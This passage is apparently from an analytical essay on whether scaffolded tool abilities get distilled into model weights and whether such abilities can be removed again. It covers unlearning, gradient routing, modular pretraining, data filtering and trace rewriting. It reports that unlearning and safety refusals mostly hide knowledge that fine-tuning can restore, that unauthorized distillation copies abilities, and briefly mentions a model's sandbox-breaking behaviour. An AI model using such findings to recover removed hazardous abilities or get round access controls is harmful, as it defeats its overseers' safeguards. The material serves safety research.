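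The biggest difference is in the tasks. Each route-finding question comes with a new map that the scaffold has to explore. An insurance flowchart stays the same for every customer, so training can store it in the weights, and the agent then follows one route through it, making one local choice at a time. Comparing two workbooks before finishing is similarly easy once the student knows to do it. The student retained the least on the chemistry task, which is the closest thing to a search in *Harness-Zero*, since the scaffold lists candidate sets of starting materials and tests them.

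The theorem is also limited to very short reasoning. *Harness-Zero*'s spreadsheet student wrote about 9,800 tokens per task over many turns, and Zhao and colleagues let their student write up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

Bash makes an even greater difference. A student that can run code can write a short program to search a map instead of searching it itself. It can also keep notes in files and get new information from each command. *Harness-Zero*'s students still had all this after the specialized scaffold was removed, so their results don't show what the weights could do alone. Zhao and colleagues' student and *AgentArk*'s had no such environment, so their results are better evidence on that point. *AgentArk*'s same-size student gained almost nothing on word problems, and ordinary practice also produced much of the gain in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

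Larger teachers explain some of the remaining successes. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected *Harness-Zero*'s 9-billion-parameter student, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogue for students of 3 and 8 billion parameters. These students could learn things from a stronger model that their own scaffolded runs would not have contained. The Branching student, by contrast, learned from its own model's search.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a way to predict whether a scaffold can be absorbed. A developer removes any material that will be available only during training, such as worked solutions or a case store, and runs the scaffold again. If most of the benefit remains, it comes from how the scaffold organizes the model's reasoning, and distillation should capture it. If the benefit disappears, the scaffold was mainly supplying information. They count live search and code execution as impossible to absorb, which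 is too strict for code, since models can learn to simulate short programs.

Strong models may not need distillation to work well without a scaffold. *Harness-Zero* gave GPT-5.6 Sol the scaffolds built for Qwen3.5-9B. With them, its score rose from 83% to 84% on spreadsheets and fell from 96.4% to 94.6% on apps. The scaffold helped much more on chemistry, where the score rose from 50% to 66%. A scaffold designed for GPT-5.6 Sol might add more. But removing the spreadsheet and app scaffolds would withdraw almost no ability, because the model could already carry out the procedures they contained.

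## Evidence from deployed models

The strongest deployed models may already do much of what once required tools and scaffolds, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the spreadsheet and app tasks. Their developers rarely publish controlled removal tests but sometimes publish scores for the same model with and without tools.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, some with images. Anthropic runs it with and without tools. According to online notes on the company's test of Claude Mythos Preview, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the tools were web search, a page reader and code execution. The model could also use up to 3 million tokens, with its context condensed every 50,000. The score with tools therefore includes help from a scaffold that keeps long runs going.

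The software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's scores for three later models: Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. The last column divides the gap by the percentage of questions the model got wrong without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points | Gap as a share of tool-free errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
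| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, the tool-free score rose by 4.1 points and the tool-available score by 0.3, so the gap roughly halved. A ceiling on the test could produce the same pattern. For example, if some questions have wrong answer keys, 65% may be close to the highest score a model can reach with tools. Each score also has a sampling error of about one point, so the differences among the first three gaps mean little.

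None of the tool-free scores in the table reaches an earlier model's score with tools. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness that gave it only images, while earlier Claude models struggled to play it even with harnesses that supplied extra tools.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret, since a model without tools can evidently outscore a model with them just because the two have different strengths. OpenAI's release page *GPT-6 Astra*, for a model that came out a day after Fable 5.1, lists a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and no tool-free score. Fable 5.1 scored higher without tools. But GPT-6 Astra is not a weaker model overall. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

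If a company's new model did better without tools than its old one did with them, distillation from tool-using runs would be only one possible cause. The new model may also be larger, or trained on newer text or with different reinforcement learning, and any of these changes could raise tool-free accuracy. Developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many tool-using runs it included.

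Some of the rise could also come from leaked answers. In the runs with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 check the transcripts for answers copied from such sites, and marked confirmed cases wrong. But companies also collect training text from the web, and blocking websites during the test doesn't stop a model from recalling leaked answers it was trained on.

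Safety filters also make the scores harder to interpret. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 on its collection of benchmarks, the filters passed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. If Anthropic's own runs used the same fallback, part of Fable 5's score comes from Opus 4.8's answers.

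Only a developer could run the controlled comparison that would show how much tool-using runs contributed.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The gap between setups is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model receives each frame as text, chooses an action, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

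*Results*, a list from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 100% in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize does not add web search or code execution by default. The two setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

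OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled without these features. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

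| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2's standard score comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's list does not include the setup used for the 97.7% score, which presumably had Anthropic's own memory features. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard setup and trails it by about two on the other, so even the ranking of the models depends on the scaffold.

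ARC Prize tests models on games it has not published. A model's weights don't contain what it learns about such a game in its first fifty moves, so either the software has to preserve that information or the model has to write it down. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the features raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the preserved history probably matters as well as the preserved reasoning.

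Part of the gap may come from training. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so they may get little practice working without it. The Countdown model that kept waiting for a calculator's reply had a similar problem. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies' models. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

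Newer models depend less on the memory features. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November. GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup outscored GPT-5.6 Sol with the memory features, although on a different set of games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a dense shorthand. The model was doing some of the scaffold's record-keeping itself, though no public evidence shows whether it learned this from scaffolded runs.

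A scaffold that contains the solution to one game does not help with another. In a test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. More general software does better. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with 30.2% on ARC Prize's list. The two scores probably cover different games, since outside developers can normally practise only on the public ones.

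GPT-6 Astra can also build scaffolding for itself. ARC Prize tested it in a separate setup, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. Deleting a purpose-built search program would therefore reduce such a model's abilities little as long as it can still run code.

Withholding the memory features would lower GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. OpenAI can enforce this for its own model because users don't see its reasoning and so can't paste it back into the prompt. With an open-weight model, anyone could write a harness that keeps the reasoning in the prompt.

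### Similar habits in different companies' models

A model's habits may help show where its abilities came from, which benchmark scores don't reveal. For example, an agent that has to cancel a flight must call the cancellation tool, but it can choose whether to look up the booking first. If two companies' models keep making the same optional choices, one model may have been trained on the other's output.

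*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to compare 18 models from eight companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies.

Response Pattern Similarity compares the wording of two agents' messages. A language model sorts each agent's messages into five stages, such as checking the customer's identity or reporting a result. It then rates, from 1 to 5, how alike the agents sound at each stage they share.

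Action Graph Similarity compares two models' tool calls by averaging three percentages. The first is how often the models agree on whether to use an optional tool, meaning one that some successful models called and others didn't. The second measures how similar their habits are, such as checking a record before and after changing it, or retrying after an error. The third measures how similarly they feed one tool's output into later calls.

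| Model compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wording, 1 to 5 | Optional tools | Checks and retries | Reuse of outputs | Average for tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.85 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 3.65 | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.42 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.70 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than any other model from outside Anthropic did. On two of the three tool-call measures, it was closer to Sonnet than Anthropic's Opus 4.1 was. In one task, where a customer wanted to exchange an item, Claude and Kimi-K2 both first looked up the customer by email, while GPT-5 first searched by name and postcode.

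To check that distillation can produce such a resemblance, Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 of Claude's trajectories. Its tool-call similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A general improvement at the tasks would probably not have moved the two scores in opposite directions. On a simpler measure, which compares the whole pattern of tool calls, the Qwen model became more similar to both models, so that measure could not identify the teacher.

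The evidence about Kimi-K2 itself is weaker. Yang and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company scored 5.9 points higher on tool-call similarity than pairs from different companies, but they compared only two same-company pairs with one cross-company pair. Changing only the sample of tasks moved the score for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 from 83.0% to 87.2%.

The pattern also depends on whether the models succeed. When both models in a pair completed a task, Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on 66% of optional tool choices, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 20%. When both failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (39%) than with Claude (36%).

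Similar habits could also come from a shared source, such as public transcripts of agents. Because every model in the study had its tools connected, the results don't show what any of them learned from a tool.

### Large-scale copying of Claude's output

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

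| Company | Exchanges | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, and giving censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agents, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, orchestration |

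The two campaigns that included tool use account for about 99% of the exchanges. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but in some prompts it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model the steps as well as the result. According to Anthropic, Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and its post includes no response from them. It also cites the campaigns in support of limits on chip exports to China. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output, according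 to Just Security.

Moonshot's alleged campaign is consistent with Kimi-K2's resemblance to Claude. But Anthropic doesn't say which Moonshot models trained on the exchanges, so the two findings don't establish whether Kimi-K2 was one of them or how much of its ability came from Claude.

### Why closing an account doesn't recall a student

Suppose a company records a million of Claude's replies, including its tool calls, and trains its own model on them. If Anthropic then closes the company's accounts, the model keeps working because it runs on the company's computers and doesn't need access to Claude. Anthropic can't disconnect the model's tools either, since the company can supply its own search engine and code interpreter.

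Removing a tool from a user's account has the same limit. If a provider switches off web search after the user has recorded thousands of searches, the user keeps the records and any model trained on them. That model can search again through another company's service, and it may retain some of the facts in the records.

Closing an account does cut off further teaching, because on-policy distillation needs a live teacher and a student can't learn from a newer teacher without access to it. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

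But a ban has to come early to prevent much learning. Yang and colleagues needed only 200 trajectories to change their student's habits, though copying harder skills probably takes far more. According to Anthropic, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still working on defences against distillation when it released Fable 5.2 in November. If the student's developer publishes the student's weights, not even that developer can withdraw the copies.

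## Whether an absorbed ability can be removed again

Removing an ability from a model's weights means changing the weights. Only someone who holds them can do that, and a developer that plans to publish a model has to do it before release. How well removal works depends mostly on how the ability got into the weights. A developer that planned for removal can sometimes undo the training exactly, but trying to delete an ability that has spread through the whole model often only hides it.

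### Adapters that detach

The simplest removable part is a LoRA adapter. A layer of a model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W. With an adapter attached, the layer instead computes

(W + BA)x,

where B and A are two much thinner tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training changes only B and A. When the operator detaches the adapter, the layer computes Wx again, exactly as it did before training.

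Detaching an adapter removes only what the adapter learned. If a developer trained the base model on tool-using runs before adding the adapter, the base model keeps what it learned from those runs. A developer can also merge an adapter by adding its update BA to the base weights W and storing the sum. Someone who has only the sum can't tell which part came from the adapter.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can choose which customers get an adapter, as Caccia and colleagues suggest for their document modules. But anyone who has downloaded both the model and the adapter can keep using them, so a developer who wants to withhold the ability from the public has to leave the adapter out of the release. An adapter may also be too small to hold the ability, as Dennis and colleagues found with customer-service procedures.

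### Deleting an ability from the whole model

If an ability has spread through the ordinary weights, the model has no separate part that can be removed to withdraw it. Machine unlearning tries to delete the ability with further training. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activations when it reads text on the unwanted subject and keeps them nearly unchanged for other text. The model then answers questions on that subject badly and most other questions about as well as before.

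Researchers test unlearning by training the model a little more to see whether the ability returns. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) applied this test to three unlearning methods, measuring performance on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Nearly all the lost performance returned after 200 training steps.

When further training brings back unlearned facts, the model may have learned them again, or they may never have left its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes these explanations. The experimenter makes the model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on some of them, and asks it about the rest. If the remaining facts are unrelated to the retrained ones and the model recovers them too, they were still in the weights. The paper cites 2024 work in which recovery exceeded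 88%.

Some unlearned models seem to resist retraining, often because they no longer work properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, while two that still worked regained 27 and 30 percentage points on the deleted subjects.

In practice, unlearning of this kind works much like a trained refusal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites the conclusion that unlearning and safety training are about equally fragile because both mostly hide knowledge. A model that has learned to decline a request can still carry it out. Similarly, a model that uses an ability only when its prompt contains certain instructions still has the ability when they are absent. A company can rely on this prompt requirement to some extent on its own servers, where it controls the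 prompt and can watch for attempts to get around the requirement. Anyone with the weights can write the prompt themselves or train the refusal away.

Unlearning is also more useful to a provider that keeps its weights private. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that such a provider could repeat the deletion with little compute after each round of training by adding the same change to the weights.

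Most of this evidence concerns factual knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports that studies of agents have begun to cover learned tool use, but that removal across several agents and later updates is still an open problem.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can behave almost identically but differ in how quickly they learn the same skill. They trained one small model on all four operations of arithmetic and another on addition and subtraction only. They then trained the first to match the second's outputs until it seemed unable to multiply or divide. When they trained both models on multiplication and division, the first learned much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs,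 learned about as slowly as the second.

This suggests that unlearning can be made to last by distilling the unlearned model into a new one. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't pick up the ability still hidden in the teacher's weights. In some tests, these students relearned the ability almost as slowly as models never trained on it. The arithmetic test comes closest of these experiments to undoing tool replacement, since it removes the ability to do the kind of work a calculator does.

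Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They set

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random noise.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.30 give a new weight of 0.200 + 0.018 = 0.218. A larger α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computation. In the small language and arithmetic tests, the method at its strongest setting matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much computation.

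The results were weaker on a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. The method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but it lowered the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

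### Confining an ability to removable parameters

A developer can also reserve part of a model for an ability before the model learns it. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that blocks parts of the gradient depending on the training example, so that chosen data changes only chosen weights.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used selective gradient masking to make a model's knowledge of biology removable. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block for biology. Articles labelled as biology ran through the whole model but changed only the reserved weights. A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved weights switched off, which trained the rest of the model to work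 without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Labelling always misses some biology, such as passages in articles on other subjects. But once the reserved weights have learned some biology, unlabelled biology tends to change those weights too. In a smaller test where Spanish was the removable ability, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from about 1 million in ordinary training.

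After removal, the Wikipedia model took 350 training steps to regain the biology knowledge it had lost. A model trained without any articles labelled as biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps, and one treated with RMU took 50. Masking made training about 5 to 6% less efficient.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) placed small modules beside the main network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch each module on or off for each user, so a single training run gives 16 combinations of abilities. Producing five separate models from filtered data, one for general use and one for each subject, would have taken five times as much training. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off removed the model's ability in that subject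 about as well as filtering the data did.

LoRA adapters for the same subjects, trained on a frozen base model, did about as well as the modules when attached one at a time but generally got worse when combined. The adapters also depended more on good labels. Roland and colleagues measured how much of a withheld subject remained in the model as the fraction of ordinary training needed to teach it that much. When half the text had no label, that fraction was 0.85 with adapters and 0.60 with modules. The researchers did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the later stages in which models usually learn to work as agents.

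Methods that reserve weights from the start can't be used on a model that is already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved knowledge within trained models instead. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. To each layer they added eight experts, copied from existing ones that the model used more for hazardous biology than for general text. They trained only the new experts on hazardous text, and trained the old ones on general text with the new ones switched off. They then removed the new experts and applied a light round of the unlearning method RMU to the rest.

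The table shows scores for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows scores after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Unlearned with RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| New experts cut out, then fine-tuned | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned with new experts attached, then cut out | 32.4% | 42.8% |

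Putting the new experts back before fine-tuning raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so most of the missing knowledge was in them. Removing them also lowered the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

The 42.8% result, which Jin and colleagues emphasize, applies to a developer who fine-tunes the full model and then cuts out the experts. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is the better guide to what that person could recover. Cutting alone had left the model at 62.9% before RMU, so fine-tuning apparently undid the RMU but not the effect of the cut. A second model, Intern-S2, shows the same pattern, with 64.3% and 64.6%, while more of the removal survived in Gemma 4. The fine-tuning data excluded life-science material, so a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge would probably recover more.

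### Leaving the ability out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to remove an ability later by leaving the relevant material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to exclude biology with possible harmful uses. The stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 to 9% of all documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents before they were dropped. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and did no measurable damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

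In agent distillation, a developer could similarly leave out chosen trajectories, such as every run that displays a customer's records. O'Brien and colleagues filtered ordinary documents, so their results don't show how well filtering trajectories would work. A skill may be harder to filter than a subject, because a keyword list can find articles about viruses, but a model could learn long multiplication from homework, accounts or program logs. Missing labels are also a problem. In Roland and colleagues' half-labelled test, filtering did no better than adapters.

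A filtered model can still use information that it reads. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. An operator who controls the search tool can therefore take the information away again by disconnecting it. This control is lost once the model is published, since anyone can connect it to a search engine.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured the same problem after unlearning. On questions about public figures, unlearning lowered a model's score from 57.7 to 44.6, but connecting tools raised it to 68.6. Further training that penalized looking up the deleted facts lowered the score with tools to 47.5. Like a refusal, avoiding these lookups is a habit that more training could probably reverse.

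*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that an agent's saved memory can also restore deleted knowledge, but that web search lowered scores on both deleted and retained facts in its tests. An operator who wants to withdraw knowledge may therefore have to remove it from the weights, the memory and the tools.

### Making recorded runs less useful to outsiders

A provider can't choose what other companies train on, but it can change the outputs they are able to record. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite a teacher model's reasoning so that it kept the right answer but made poor training data for student models. They had a language model propose rewriting instructions, tested these by training small student models on the rewritten reasoning, and used the scores to find better instructions.

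The rewriting lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original reasoning, and left it below 20% on both GSM8K and the MATH benchmark. Paraphrasing the rewritten text before training made the students perform even worse. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. That gain depended on using a much larger rewriter, with 120 billion parameters compared with the teacher's 7 billion. A company protecting its best model doesn't have a much stronger model to do the rewriting.

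The student models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters and learned only by ordinary training on the recorded text. The final answers stay correct, so a student trained by reinforcement learning to match them might avoid much of the harm. Agent runs probably leave less room for rewriting, because the tool calls still have to work.

Ma and colleagues also hid a watermark in 10% of the recorded solutions, so that student models trained on them respond to a secret phrase in a recognizable way. With 20 test questions, they detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials on these students, with false alarms in at most 2%. This could help a company prove the kind of copying that Anthropic alleges, but it doesn't remove any ability from the student.

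### What disconnecting a tool still withdraws

A model may memorize a password or access key from its training runs, but the bank or email provider that issued it can cancel it. Payments and messages have to go through the provider's server, which rejects cancelled keys, so the model can't send them, however skilled it is, unless it can get another key. Similarly, a model can't move a robot arm or run a laboratory machine once the operator has cut the connection.

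Disconnecting a source of live data or private records also still removes the model's access to them, unless someone has trained the private records into the model or another tool or user supplies the same information.

Long, exact computations remain hard to absorb into a model's weights. Even a model that made only one error in a million steps, far fewer than the code world models Rahmani tested made, would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of simulating ten million steps correctly. An ordinary processor can run that many simple steps in a fraction of a second. Withdrawing an interpreter therefore limits users of a hosted model. It hardly limits someone who has the weights, because they can install Python for free, unless the calculation needs a large computing cluster that the operator controls.

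### The case for keeping abilities in external services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes very capable AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks, instead of a single agent that does everything. If a dangerous ability exists only in one service, an operator can restrict it by restricting access to that service. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a provider could keep sensitive information in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. Their filtered models suit this approach because they lack the information but can use it when someone supplies it.

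The main objection is that absorbing the ability is often cheaper and faster, as it was for Dennis and colleagues' customer-service agents and Zhou and colleagues' vision model. A company might build abilities into a model's weights for these savings alone, without meaning to weaken anyone's control. The incentive is strongest for work that is frequent, stable and easy to compute, such as reading charts or following an insurance procedure.

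For other work, using the service is more efficient than training the ability into the weights. Simulating a long program token by token takes far more computation than running it, and a model that memorizes changing facts needs retraining whenever they change. Houliston and colleagues found that teaching a model to query a database instead takes little training.

Abilities can also leak through a service, because customers can record its output and train models on it. How much those models gain depends on what the service returns. Zhou and colleagues' model gained about twice as much from reasoning that included the tools' measurements as from final answers alone. A copied model would probably gain less from a service that returns only results, but users would also find those results harder to check.

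Removable modules weaken the argument from cost because they avoid the delay of an outside call and the provider can still switch them off. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, the modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them. However, the provider has to keep the modules' weights private, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for agent skills in a model as large as today's leading ones.
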